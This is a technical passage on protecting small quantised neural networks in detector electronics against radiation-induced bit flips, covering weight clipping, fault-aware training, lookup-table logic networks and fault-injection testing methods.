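Giving each layer its own range makes the largest difference to accuracy when bits flip, and it needs almost no extra logic in fixed point with power-of-two scales. Rounding to the nearest value instead of truncating adds no logic to the chip, because software rounds the weights before loading them. The asymmetric range is less attractive for instruments because it needs the zero-point arithmetic described earlier.

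The training loop then repeats five steps:

1. Clip every full-precision weight to the range from −w_max to w_max.
2. Quantise the weights.
3. Calculate the loss and its gradient with the quantised weights.
4. Flip each stored bit with probability p and calculate the loss and gradient again for the same examples.
5. Combine the two gradients and use them to update the full-precision weights.

The loop therefore minimises

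loss = L(Q(w)) + L(flip(Q(w)))

where Q quantises the weights and "flip" applies a new random pattern at each step. Including the clean loss protects accuracy without faults and stabilises training. Flipping bits from the very start could prevent the network from learning at all, so Stutz and colleagues waited until the clean loss had fallen below 1.75.

These are the results with w_max = 0.1. The networks trained with flips all used a BER of 1%.

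| Training | Bits | No flips | 0.5% flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust format only | 8 | 95.7% | 88.7% | 68.0% | 31.4% |
| With clipping | 8 | 95.2% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| With clipping and flips | 8 | 95.1% | 93.6% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| With clipping | 4 | 94.7% | 92.3% | 89.4% | 84.2% |
| With clipping and flips | 4 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 91.7% | 90.2% |

Clipping accounts for most of the improvement. At a bit error rate of 1%, it adds 23 percentage points at 8 bits, and training with bit flips adds another 1.5. Training with bit flips helps more at higher error rates and at 4 bits. Below 4 bits, the robust format alone did not produce robust networks, so clipping became essential.

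Yayla and Kumar object that flipping bits during training is slow, reduces clean accuracy and scales badly to large networks. It does slow training, because each step needs two passes through the network and a random decision for every bit. But in the table above, flips reduced clean accuracy by only 0.1 points more than clipping alone. The extra computing time should also be acceptable for a network as small as ECON-T's.

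### Why clipping works only if the signal spreads out

A smaller range does not help if the signal shrinks with it. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs that all carry the same signal, with a value of 1.

| Ten stored weights | Range of the format | Weighted sum | Largest change from one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1, nine of 0 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 (100% of the sum) |
| One of 0.1, nine of 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 (100%) |
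| Ten of 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 (10%) |

Only spreading the signal over all ten weights reduces the relative error; rescaling the weights, as in the middle row, leaves it unchanged. Spreading the signal requires inputs that carry overlapping information, and a network with 2,288 weights may have much less overlap than one with 5.5 million.

The formula for flipped integer weights explains why clipping matters more than training with flips. For one weighted sum with squared loss and a format covering −R to R, flips at a small BER of p raise the average loss by about

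(4/3) × p × R² × (x₁² + x₂² + …)

The weights do not appear in this expression. Input noise penalises large weights, but flips at a fixed range penalise all sets of weights in a single neuron almost equally. Training can reduce the damage from flips only by narrowing the range or by changing the activations that reach the neuron. In a deep network, training with flips can also make use of the activation functions, which may explain its smaller additional benefit.

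The usual cross-entropy loss rewards a classifier for high confidence, which requires large differences between the class scores. If no weight can be large, the network must spread the signal across many weights to produce those differences. Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class to 0.9 instead of 1 and so removes the reward for very high confidence.

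| w_max (8-bit weights) | No flips | 0.1% flipped | 1% flipped | 1% flipped, with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 95.7% | 94.5% | 68.0% | not listed |
| 0.15 | 95.6% | 94.7% | 86.9% | 70.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 94.4% | 91.1% | 89.4% |
| 0.05 | 94.6% | 94.1% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| 0.025 | 92.9% | 92.6% | 91.8% | not listed |

Label smoothing removed most of the benefit at the loosest limit, which supports the explanation. At a limit of 0.05, it made almost no difference, so a tight limit seems to force the signal to spread even without the reward for high confidence.

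The 0.1% column is more relevant to most instruments. At that rate, a limit of 0.15 raises accuracy by only 0.2 points, and every tighter limit lowers it. Clipping hard enough to tolerate a BER of 1% would therefore reduce accuracy on a chip whose BER never exceeds 0.1%.

Yayla and Kumar instead widen the gap between class scores directly. Their loss function subtracts a margin from the correct class's score. If the correct class scores 5 and the only other class scores 2, the ordinary loss is 0.05, which leaves training little to improve. With a margin of 4, the correct score counts as 1, so the loss rises to 1.3 and training keeps pushing the scores apart. A smooth limit also stops the scores from growing indefinitely.

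At a BER of 1%, this raised the accuracy of a 4-bit clothing classifier by 15 points over ordinary training, but the gains were smaller at 8 bits. A 2-bit ResNet-18 trained slowly or unstably, and its accuracy stalled at about 60% even with the ordinary loss. The multi-bit tests did not include networks trained with flips, so they do not show that the margin can replace training with flips. The method needs class scores, so it doesn't apply to the fusion camera network or to the ECON-T compressor.

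### Letting training choose the limits

A single clipping limit rarely suits every layer. In the extended version of their work, Stutz and colleagues gave each layer its own limit, which further improved robustness. Chitsaz, Mordido and colleagues (2023) made each layer's range trainable in *Training DNNs Resilient to Adversarial and Random Bit-Flips by Learning Quantization Ranges*.

This approach learns each layer's clipping limit α along with the weights. The network uses α in place of any weight above it, so changing α changes the values used for the clipped weights, and the gradient for α comes from them. A penalty on α² lowers the limit until the loss of accuracy balances the penalty. Too strong a penalty reduces clean accuracy.

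Rahaman and Bhunia separated the effect of the range from the effect of the network's sensitivity. Their range term penalises the largest 1% of weights in each layer, and their gradient term makes the loss less sensitive to the most critical weights. They fine-tuned an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ten epochs, then flipped real sign bits one at a time. The last column gives the average rise in loss for the 100 most damaging flips they found.

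| Training term | Clean accuracy | Size of a sign-bit flip, relative | Rise in loss per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| Range | 95.1% | 0.51 | 0.012 |
| Gradient | 94.5% | 0.99 | 0.030 |
| Gradient, ten times stronger | 94.1% | 1.07 | 0.031 |
| Both | 94.9% | 0.51 | 0.009 |

The range term alone cut the damage from bit flips by about 60% without reducing accuracy. The strong gradient term reduced the number of weights rated highly sensitive by almost two thirds, but real flips did as much damage as before. Tests of such methods should therefore include real flips as well as gradients.

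The range term can help only in layers with a few unusually large weights. In the first layer of this network, the largest weight was 1.7 times the 99th percentile, and 92% of the highly sensitive weights stayed above the threshold. Small instrument networks may have many layers without unusually large weights.

Activations can also be limited. Klachko and colleagues trained a limit for each layer, using the gradients of the activations that exceed it and a penalty that lowers it. The trained limits worked at least as well as limits they had tuned by hand. Lowering the limit directly reduces noise in their analogue circuit but not in a digital one, where a saturating limit still caps the error that a flipped weight can pass on. If the limit is too low, the remaining values lie close together and the weights need more precision.

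Limits that suit a classifier can harm a network that estimates a quantity. Capping class scores of 6 and 2 at 4 gives 4 and 2, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. But if the fusion camera network caps a mode amplitude of 6 at 4, the controller receives a value a third too low. Large amplitudes may also be too rare in the training data to have much influence on a learned limit.

Clipping works in classifiers partly because their loss keeps rewarding larger outputs, which squared loss does not do. A loose limit may therefore have no effect on a regression network, while a tight one may prevent it from producing the largest values it needs. Engineers should leave the output layer unclipped at first and check the error separately for small and large signals.

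### Faults that differ from the training faults

Training on one fixed pattern of bit flips works badly, even if the pattern comes from the actual chip. Stutz and colleagues trained a network without clipping on a fixed pattern covering 2.5% of the bits. It was 92.1% accurate with that pattern but only 85.9% accurate with the subset of those flips that corresponds to a BER of 1%, because it had come to depend on some of the faults. A network trained with clipping did better on its own pattern, but its accuracy fell to 38.4% with new random patterns at a BER of 2.5%. Radiation hits different bits each time, so training needs new patterns at every step.

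Selecting harmful faults for training carries a similar risk. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) estimates how much each weight or activation matters and injects faults mainly into the most important ones. This cut the effort of finding faults for training by a factor of more than 12. The resulting network resists the faults used in its training, but engineers still need to test it on others.

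Training protects much less against deliberately chosen flips. Rahaman and Bhunia attacked their own network and four earlier defences, including the one by Chitsaz and colleagues, by repeatedly searching for the next most damaging bit. Without an error-correcting code, all five fell to chance accuracy within 50 to 100 flips. In their extended study, Stutz and colleagues trained on adversarial flips and kept 73.8% accuracy after up to 320 of them. The two studies used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable, but even 73.8% is about 20 points below normal accuracy.

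Radiation can, by chance, flip one of the bits that do the most damage when flipped, and training for good average performance does not guarantee that such a flip will be harmless.

### A test plan for a small instrument network

A test plan should use one error rate for training and several for evaluation. The plan below is for a network like ECON-T's, with 13,728 weight bits, trained at a bit error rate (BER) of 10⁻³.

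| Test | BER | Average flips | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0 | 0 | Measures the cost in clean performance |
| Independent flips | 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 | Represents normal operation |
| Independent flips | 10⁻³ | 14 | Matches the training |
| Independent flips | 10⁻² | 137 | Covers a missed rewrite or an underestimated flux |
| Bursts of adjacent bits | 10⁻³ | 14, from about 5 strikes | Tests correlated faults |
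| Flips only in leading bits | 10⁻³ | 14 | Tests a fault along one memory column |
| Flips only from 0 to 1, then only from 1 to 0 | 10⁻³ | 14 | Tests unequal flip probabilities |

The correlated tests can be much harsher than the others at the same BER. In 6-bit weights, 14 leading-bit flips cause about 4.5 times the total squared change of 14 random flips. Stutz and colleagues saw a similar effect with error patterns measured on memory chips. Their network was 90.6% accurate at a BER of 2.75% on a chip with nearly independent errors, but about as accurate (91.0%) at a BER of only 1.08% on a chip with errors aligned along columns.

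The comparison needs four versions of the network: one trained with ordinary QAT, one with clipping, one with bit flips and one with both. Each version needs several training runs, and all of them should be tested on the same flip patterns so that no version benefits from easier ones. At a BER of 10⁻⁴, a quarter of the patterns contain no flips, so 50 patterns are too few. A thousand would be practical for a network this small. The results should include the worst 5% of patterns as well as the average, because a few disastrous flips can have little effect on the average.

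Engineers should choose the clipping limit using one set of patterns and report results on another. They should also repeat the tests with sensor noise, including noise 20% stronger than modelled and noise shared between channels. They should do all of this in the bit-accurate software described earlier. If the network meets the specification in every test with clipping alone, it does not need training with bit flips.

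## Replacing arithmetic with lookup tables

Flipping the leading bit of a weight still moves it by half its range, no matter how the network is trained. Logic and lookup-table networks avoid this because they have no weights. Their learned parameters are the entries of small truth tables, so a flipped bit changes one stored output instead of a number that multiplies an input. On small tasks, these networks tolerate far higher bit error rates (BERs) than floating-point and binary networks, and they can be much smaller. But a circuit with hard-wired tables is difficult to update when the sensor drifts.

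### A network made of truth tables

A lookup table with K binary inputs stores one output bit for each of the 2^K possible input patterns. A two-input table has four entries, for the patterns 00, 01, 10 and 11. The entries 0, 0, 0, 1 make an AND gate, and 0, 1, 1, 0 make an exclusive-or (XOR) gate. There are 16 ways to fill in four entries, so the table can act as any of 16 gates. The outputs of one layer of tables are the inputs of the next.

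Measurements must first be converted to bits. The usual method, thermometer encoding, compares a value with a series of increasing thresholds and produces one bit per threshold. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a reading of 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0.

The circuit classifies an input by counting the ones at its output gates. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 1,000 output gates divided among ten classes, with 100 gates each. The circuit predicts the class whose gates output the most ones. A network that estimates a quantity can scale and shift the count instead, but 100 gates give only 101 possible values.

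### Training the tables and fixing them as logic

Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, and gates do not. During training, Petersen and colleagues therefore let each signal take any value from 0 to 1 and treat it as the probability that the bit is 1. For independent inputs with probabilities a and b, three of the 16 gates become

AND = ab

OR = a + b − ab

XOR = a + b − 2ab

Each gate has 16 trainable numbers, which a softmax turns into one probability per function. The gate's output is the average of the 16 results, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the inputs a and b are 0.9 and 0.2, and the gate is 70% OR, 20% XOR and 10% AND. The three functions give 0.92, 0.74 and 0.18, so the output is 0.81. After training, the most probable function, here OR, replaces the mixture. On handwritten digits, this step changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points because most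 gates had already converged to one function.

The method fails for larger tables because it needs a trainable number for every possible function, and a six-input table has 2⁶⁴ of them, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (Bacellar, Susskind and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the table's 64 entries directly. Each entry is a real number during training, and its sign determines the final bit.

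The method estimates how an input bit affects the output by comparing table entries. Suppose a two-input table holds −0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.9 for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so that the signs form an XOR gate, and the current input is 01. Flipping the first bit changes the result from 0.8 to −0.9, a difference of −1.7. The method also uses entries further from the current input, but gives them less weight. Here it adds 0.55, half the difference between the entries for 10 and 00, which brings the total to −1.15. Training uses this total as the gradient for the first input.

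*WARP Logic Neural Networks* (Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approximation makes training unstable in deep networks. It describes each table by a polynomial with 2^K coefficients, which has an exact gradient. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that adding layers to networks of two-input gates reduced accuracy even with improved starting values, and traced the problem to describing each gate with 16 numbers. Its version uses four numbers per gate and needs 8.5 times fewer training steps.

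### One wrong entry affects one input pattern

In their 2026 study of bit flips, Bacellar and colleagues prove that a flipped table entry changes the output for exactly one of the 2^K input patterns. If all patterns are equally likely, the table is wrong for a quarter of inputs when K is 2 and for 1 in 64 when K is 6. A flipped weight, by contrast, alters the weighted sum whenever its input is not zero.

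Input patterns in real data are not equally likely. If 00 occurs 70% of the time and the other three patterns 10% each, a flip in the entry for 00 corrupts 70% of outputs and a flip in any other entry corrupts 10%. The average over the four entries is still 25%, so uneven inputs change the damage from a particular flip but not the average over random flips. Some entries may never be used. If a table's two input bits show whether the same measurement is above 0.25 and above 0.75, the pattern 01 never occurs, because no value is below 0.25 and above 0.75.

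Larger tables also collect more flips. The table below assumes a BER of 1%.

| Inputs per table | Entries | Patterns affected by one flip | Chance of at least one wrong entry | Chance that a given lookup is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 16 | 6.3% | 15% | 1% |
| 6 | 64 | 1.6% | 47% | 1% |

*Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (Thornton, 2026) gives the 47% figure for six-input tables. The last column stays the same because each lookup reads exactly one stored bit. At a fixed bit error rate, larger tables therefore help only if they reduce the number of lookups the network needs.

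Much of the protection comes from counting many outputs. Suppose a one-layer network has two classes with 100 tables each, and an image produces 70 ones for the correct class and 40 for the other. At a BER of p, the average gap shrinks from 30 to 30(1 − 2p), with a standard deviation of √(200p(1 − p)). At 10% the gap is 24 and the standard deviation is 4.2, so the network almost always chooses correctly. At 20% they are 18 and 5.7, and at 50% the average gap is zero. Further layers weaken this protection. If 10% of first-layer outputs are wrong, a six-input table in the second layer receives six correct bits only 53% of the time.

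### Accuracy with 10% of the stored bits flipped

Bacellar and colleagues flipped table entries in networks trained on the four small tasks described earlier. Average accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points at a BER of 10% and by 8 points at 20%, and reached chance level only at 50%. The arithmetic baselines were convolutional networks, which apply small filters across their input. The 32-, 16- and 8-bit floating-point versions were already at chance level at a BER of 1%, the lowest rate compared, and the binary version failed at a slightly higher rate.

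This comparison did not include an integer network, which most instrument designers would use. Stutz and colleagues trained a clipped 8-bit network that still classified 91% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly at a BER of 1%. The advantage over a well-trained fixed-point network is therefore probably smaller, at least at that rate.

The lookup-table networks also took up only about 3 to 8 kilobytes. According to Bacellar and colleagues, current results do not show that lookup tables alone can replace large convolutional networks or transformers. Other groups have applied the approach to heartbeat classification, in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026), and to continuous control, in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025).

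The test flipped only table entries, so it is a poor model of an FPGA that stores its configuration in SRAM, where radiation can also change the wiring. On the common Zynq-7000, more than 90% of the configuration bits control the wiring, according to *Optimum Reconfiguration of Routing Interconnection Network in APSoC Fabrics* (2020). A wiring fault could affect many input patterns instead of one.

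### A track filter inside a pixel detector

Bileska and colleagues tested logic networks on the smart-pixel filter from the background section. A charged particle leaves a cluster of charge in neighbouring pixels. The magnetic field bends low-momentum tracks more sharply, which changes the cluster's shape. The filter uses 13 charge values and the track's position to sort clusters into three classes: high momentum, low momentum with positive charge, and low momentum with negative charge. Discarding the low-momentum clusters reduces the data that must leave the detector.

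The logic network uses two-input gates and 100 thresholds for each of the 14 inputs. The comparison network uses ordinary weighted sums with quantised weights and 8-bit inputs. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across the three classes, so random guessing scores 33%.

| | Logic network | Quantised arithmetic network |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy without faults | 80.7% | 79.8% |
| Logic elements (lookup tables plus flip-flops) | 14,418 | 275,815 |
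| Input bits | 1,400 | 112 |
| Balanced accuracy with 10% of input bits flipped | 47% | 36% |
| Same, after training with 10% flips | 72% | 46% |

The logic network is about 19 times smaller, which leaves room for a more capable design. A convolutional logic network that reads the charge at eight moments instead of one reached over 84% with similar resources. An earlier arithmetic design based on the same idea had about 36 times as many parameters as the simple filter, and its designers did not implement it in hardware.

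### What the resource count leaves out

The 14,418 logic elements do not include the thermometer encoder, which needs a comparator for every threshold. In *Implementation and Analysis of Thermometer Encoding in DWN FPGA Accelerators*, Mecik and Kumm (2025) measured how much hardware the encoder uses in networks that classify particle jets. They reduced the inputs to between 6 and 9 bits to keep the encoder small.

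| Tables in the network | Accuracy with encoder | FPGA lookup tables without encoder | With encoder | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.2% | 20 | 64 | 3.20 times |
| 50 | 74.0% | 110 | 311 | 2.83 times |
| 360 | 75.6% | 720 | 1,697 | 2.36 times |
| 2,400 | 76.3% | 4,972 | 7,011 | 1.41 times |

The encoder matters less as the network grows. The missing encoder cannot account for most of the difference, because even a 3.2-fold increase would bring the pixel filter to only about 46,000 logic elements, a sixth of the arithmetic network's total.

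A more serious concern is that Bileska and colleagues did not compare their lookup tables with an arithmetic network compressed with HGQ, the method described earlier that learns a separate bit width for each weight. On jet tagging, an HGQ network reached 75.0% accuracy with 1,540 lookup tables and five multiplier blocks. With its encoder, the 360-table network above is almost the same size and only slightly more accurate. If the two groups prepared their data in the same way, lookup tables save little or no area on this task. The 19-fold saving might also be smaller against a pixel filter compressed with HGQ.

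Both pixel-filter counts come from FPGA synthesis, before the software places the components and routes the wires. The intended product is an ASIC, where the ratio could differ.

### Why 10% of the input bits means different things

The robustness test flips 10% of the input bits, which is 140 bits for the logic network and about 11 for the arithmetic one. Each flip does much less harm to the logic network, because flipping one thermometer bit changes the number of ones by only 1 in 100, while flipping the leading bit of an 8-bit reading shifts it by half the range.

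At a 10% flip rate, the typical error in an 8-bit reading is about 17% of the range. A 100-bit thermometer-coded reading with 60 bits set would end up with about 58 set, give or take 3, which is a typical error of about 4% if the thresholds are evenly spaced. The comparison is rough because the gates read individual bits instead of the total, but it suggests that much of the robustness comes from the redundant encoding rather than the logic. A fairer test would flip bits in the 8-bit readings before they reach the encoder, or give both networks thermometer-coded inputs.

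Without fault-aware training, the arithmetic network scored 36%, barely above chance, and the logic network scored 47%, which is probably too low for a useful filter. Training with flips raised the logic network's score by 25 points, more than twice its original 11-point lead over the arithmetic network.

Flipping 10% of the passing data is closer to what happens on a very noisy data link than to the effect of radiation on the chip. Radiation would almost never flip that much, because the data spend only nanoseconds there. Bileska and colleagues did not test flips in the signals between gates.

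### Updating the filter as the sensor ages

The pixel filter needs retraining during its life because of the sensor drift described in the background section. At the heaviest damage that Shekar and colleagues simulated, equivalent to 10¹⁶ neutrons per square centimetre, the retrained arithmetic filter kept a share of interesting tracks within 7 percentage points of the original and removed a share of data within 2 points of the original. With realistic electronic noise added to the same damage, the losses stayed within 10 points for tracks kept and 9 points for data removed.

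An arithmetic network that stores its weights in registers can be updated by loading new weights. Updating a logic network is harder because the design software simplifies its circuit before manufacture. For example, if a trained gate passes on its first input unchanged, the software replaces it with a wire. If retraining later requires an AND gate at that point, the chip has no gate there to change.

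Bileska and colleagues therefore tested gates that remain programmable. Each one stores its four table entries in flip-flops, and its two inputs select which entry to output. These gates need extra storage and selection logic, and the software can no longer simplify them away. Making every gate programmable took about 17 times the resources of the fixed circuit.

This would cancel nearly all of the 19-fold saving if the arithmetic network could accept new weights without extra hardware. It would probably need more, because hls4ml's latency strategy builds the weights in as constants, and rewritable weights need larger multipliers. A fair comparison would require programmable versions of both networks.

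Keeping the first four layers fixed and making only the last three programmable requires less hardware. After retraining on damaged-sensor data, this design kept 99% of the fully programmable network's accuracy with 37% of its hardware, which is about six times as much as the fixed circuit uses. The team also tried making only selected gates programmable, either those whose function was least certain after training or those that changed when the network was retrained for a different amount of damage. Neither method beat making whole layers programmable, so designers may not need to predict the damage precisely.

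Making the gates programmable also reintroduces stored bits that radiation can flip. The last three layers contain 11,550 gates and store 46,200 bits, about four times as many as the arithmetic filter would need for its 2,307 parameters at 5 bits each. At ECON-T's design flux and flip rate per bit, one of those bits would flip about every five minutes without protection, and pixel detectors sit closer to the collisions. Each flip would affect only one of the four input patterns of one gate, but the study did not measure the effect on accuracy.

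A first chip that runs a logic network on a built-in block of FPGA logic is due to enter manufacture in 2027. Such a block would let retraining change the network's connections as well as its table entries.

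## Finding the bits that matter by fault injection

The formulas in earlier sections predict the average damage from a flipped bit, but they can't identify which bits cause most of the damage in a particular trained network. Engineers find these bits by fault injection, flipping bits on purpose and measuring the effect on the output. ECON-T is small enough that they can test every weight bit. In larger networks, they have to sample bits to estimate how many matter, or rank bits to try to put the worst first.

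### Testing every weight bit

The simplest campaign flips one weight bit at a time in the bit-accurate software described earlier:

1. Run a fixed set of test inputs through the undamaged network and record the score.
2. Flip one stored bit.
3. Run the same inputs again and record the change in the score.
4. Restore the bit and check that the original outputs return.
5. Repeat with the next bit.

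Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024), in *FKeras*, ran campaigns of this kind with a tool of the same name for hls4ml networks. They used 20,000 inputs for each flip in ECON-T, so testing all 13,728 weight bits would take about 275 million inferences. In principle, the manufactured chip could run them in under 8 seconds at the input and weight-loading speeds given earlier. The engineer would load a set of weights with one wrong bit for each flip tested.

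Every flip needs to be tested on the same inputs because most flips have small effects. If the error on a single input has a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between averages over two separate sets of 20,000 inputs has an uncertainty of 0.005. An average flip changes ECON-T's error by about 0.0045, so testing each flip on new inputs would hide most of the effects.

The engineer also has to define what counts as a failure. Weng and colleagues call a bit in ECON-T sensitive if flipping it raises the average error at all. If the specification allows a 5% loss, the bits whose flips cause a larger loss have to be counted separately, so the campaign should record the size of each change.

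Single-bit flips are only one possible fault model. Testing every pair of bits in ECON-T would take 94 million runs. But if the bits lie in one row, only 13,727 pairs are adjacent, so a campaign can also test every two-bit burst.

When a test injects many simultaneous flips, their number should come from the specification. Weng and colleagues flipped 960 random bits at once, assuming that an unprotected ECON-T suffers a flip every 15 seconds and reloads its weights every four hours. The cross-section and design flux given earlier imply only about 14 flips in four hours, so the test injected about 70 times as many. About 13% of the 14,000 trials still produced no error, although each must have hit hundreds of sensitive bits, so the effects of single flips don't simply add up.

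### How many flips a sample needs

For a larger network, engineers can flip a random sample of the bits and estimate the fraction that causes a failure. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, give the usual formula for the sample size:

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, p is the expected fraction of failures, and t depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). Engineers rarely know p in advance, so they usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

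For ECON-T and a margin of one percentage point, e²(N − 1) is 1.3727 and t²p(1 − p) is 0.9604. The sample size is therefore 13,728 / (1 + 1.3727 / 0.9604), or about 5,650 flips. If 40% of them cause a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true fraction lies between 39% and 41%.

| Network | Weight bits | Flips for a 1-point margin | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECON-T | 13,728 | 5,651 | 41% |
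| Larger ECON-T variant | 61,344 | 8,304 | 14% |
| Small CIFAR-10 classifier | 459,520 | 9,407 | 2% |
| Any very large network | Over a billion | 9,604 | Close to zero |

Sampling saves a lot of work in large networks but little in ECON-T, where testing every bit takes only 2.4 times as many flips as testing a sample of 5,651. A sample of that size also has a 59% chance of missing the most damaging bit.

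A sample spread over the whole network also gives little information about its parts. Ruospo and colleagues calculated that ResNet-20 needed a sample of 16,625 faults for a 1-point margin of error at 99% confidence. Only 27 of these faults fell in the first layer, and the average margin for a single layer was 1.57 points. To compare layers and bit positions, they apply the sample-size formula separately to each bit position in each layer. For ECON-T's two layers and six bit positions, this would require about 11,500 flips, or 84% of all the bits.

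Choosing a different p for each bit position reduces the number of tests. Flipping the lowest bits of a floating-point weight hardly changes it, so p is close to zero there and a small sample is enough. For ResNet-20, this cut the number of injections from 4.9 million to 208,000. The estimates agreed well with the results of a campaign that tested all 17 million possible faults and took 37 days.

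These were stuck-at faults, which hold a bit permanently at 0 or 1. For every bit, one of these faults matches the existing value and changes nothing. The fraction of faults that cause failures is therefore half what it would be for bit flips, so figures from the two fault models are not directly comparable.

### Using the value of the weight

*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the sample further by considering each number's value as well as the position of the flipped bit. In 32-bit floating point, flipping the highest exponent bit makes 0.7 enormous but turns 3.0 into almost zero. Flipping the same bit can therefore be disastrous in one weight and fairly harmless in another.

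For each bit position in a layer, TreeFI works as follows:

1. It divides the weights into intervals within which a flip changes the value by a similar amount. A regression tree, a simple model that splits data at thresholds, chooses the boundaries.
2. It gives each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, which rises with the average size of the change.
3. It divides the injections among the intervals in proportion to W × √(r(1 − r)), where W is the fraction of weights in the interval.
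4. It measures the failure rate in each interval and averages these rates, using W as the weighting.

The square root is the standard deviation of an outcome that happens with probability r, so intervals with less predictable outcomes get more injections. Suppose one interval holds 90% of the weights and has r = 0.02, while another holds 10% and has r = 0.5. The second interval gets 28% of the injections. If 1% of flips in the first interval and 40% in the second cause a failure, the estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. Counting every injection equally would give about 12%, because the second interval makes up 28% of the sample but only 10% of the weights.

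On three image classifiers, TreeFI needed 6.4 to 17.9 times fewer weight injections than the earlier method with a separate p for each bit position. For the smallest network, the campaign took 1.5 hours instead of 14.5. The failure rates from the two methods differed by less than 0.03 percentage points on average. For faults in activations, whose values vary more, TreeFI needed about 45 times fewer injections on average.

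All these tests used 32-bit floating point. Bires and colleagues expect the method to work for quantised integers too, but the savings could be small. In a fixed-point layer, flipping a given bit changes every weight by the same amount, so the regression tree would have almost nothing to separate.

### How FKeras ranks the bits

Testing a sample of bits gives an estimate of how many matter but leaves most bits untested. In the FKeras study, a sampling campaign based on Ruospo and colleagues' method missed 76% of the sensitive bits in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its estimate of the failure rate may still be accurate, but an engineer who wants to protect particular bits needs them ranked by sensitivity.

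FKeras first gives every weight a score based on the Hessian:

score = λ₁(v₁·θ)v₁ + λ₂(v₂·θ)v₂ + … + λₖ(vₖ·θ)vₖ

Here θ is the list of all weights. The vectors v₁ to vₖ are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply (eigenvectors of the Hessian), and λ₁ to λₖ are the curvatures along them (the corresponding eigenvalues). FKeras finds both by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian without storing the whole matrix, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

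The score multiplies the curvature by the size of the weight, so it can rank weights in the wrong order. Suppose a network has two weights, 0.5 and 0.1, and the second derivatives of the loss are 1 and 4. The scores are 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the first weight ranks higher. But if the loss is quadratic and at its minimum, a flip that changes the first weight by 1 raises the loss by 0.5, while the same change to the second raises it by 2. The second derivatives alone would rank these two weights correctly.

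FKeras then ranks the bits, with the leading bits of all the weights first, sorted by weight score, followed by all the second bits, and so on. Weng and colleagues compared this order with the true one, which they found by flipping each bit of a medium-sized ECON-T network. This network has 12,720 weight bits instead of 13,728 because its filters are smaller and the count leaves out biases. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

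| Order of testing | All bits | Leading bits only |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Bit position only | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Bit position, then gradient | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Bit position, then Hessian score | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Bit position accounts for most of the overall correlation, and the Hessian score mainly helps rank bits in the same position. The paper also gives a correlation of 0.51 for the leading bits in another comparison, so the figure of 0.75 is uncertain.

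Most single flips did little harm. The undamaged network had an error of 1.10, and a single flip changed that error by 0.4% on average. Flips in leading bits changed it by 1.8% on average and accounted for 71% of the total change over all bits. Faults in the filter layer generally did more damage than faults in the layer after it.

### Why a larger network can have fewer sensitive bits

Weng and colleagues also flipped every bit in a smaller and a larger version of the network. The last two columns below give the expected number of flips at a bit error rate (BER) of 10⁻⁴.

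| Version | Bits per weight | Weight bits | Sensitive bits | All flips | Flips in sensitive bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 10,240 | 10,240 (100%) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 6 | 12,720 | 8,080 (63.5%) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Large | 5 and 7 | 61,344 | about 4,020 (6.55%) | 6.1 | 0.4 |

The large version receives six times as many flips as the small one, but fewer of them hit a sensitive bit. Its error without faults is also lower, at 0.807 compared with 1.10 for the medium version. However, the three versions differ in precision and layer structure as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A tiny rise in error also counts the same as a large one.

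This result seems to contradict the test by Bacellar and colleagues, in which the widest network failed first at a fixed BER, but the number format explains much of the difference. Their networks used 32-bit floating point, so each extra weight added another exponent bit that could ruin the output. ECON-T's fixed-point weights have no exponent bits, so extra weights can be harmless.

Many of the extra weights in the large version seem to be harmless. It has 8,992 weights but only about 4,020 sensitive bits, so for at least 55% of its weights, flipping the leading bit doesn't raise the error. Some of these weights may contribute so little that a designer could remove them.

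If a designer removed 50,000 harmless bits from the large version, the network would look more fragile because the share of sensitive bits would rise from 6.55% to 35%, even though their number would stay the same. This may partly explain why *Fault Tolerance in Quantized and Pruned Convolutional Neural Networks* reports greater sensitivity in more heavily pruned fixed-point networks. To compare two designs, an engineer should multiply the number of sensitive bits by the average damage from flipping one, instead of comparing percentages.

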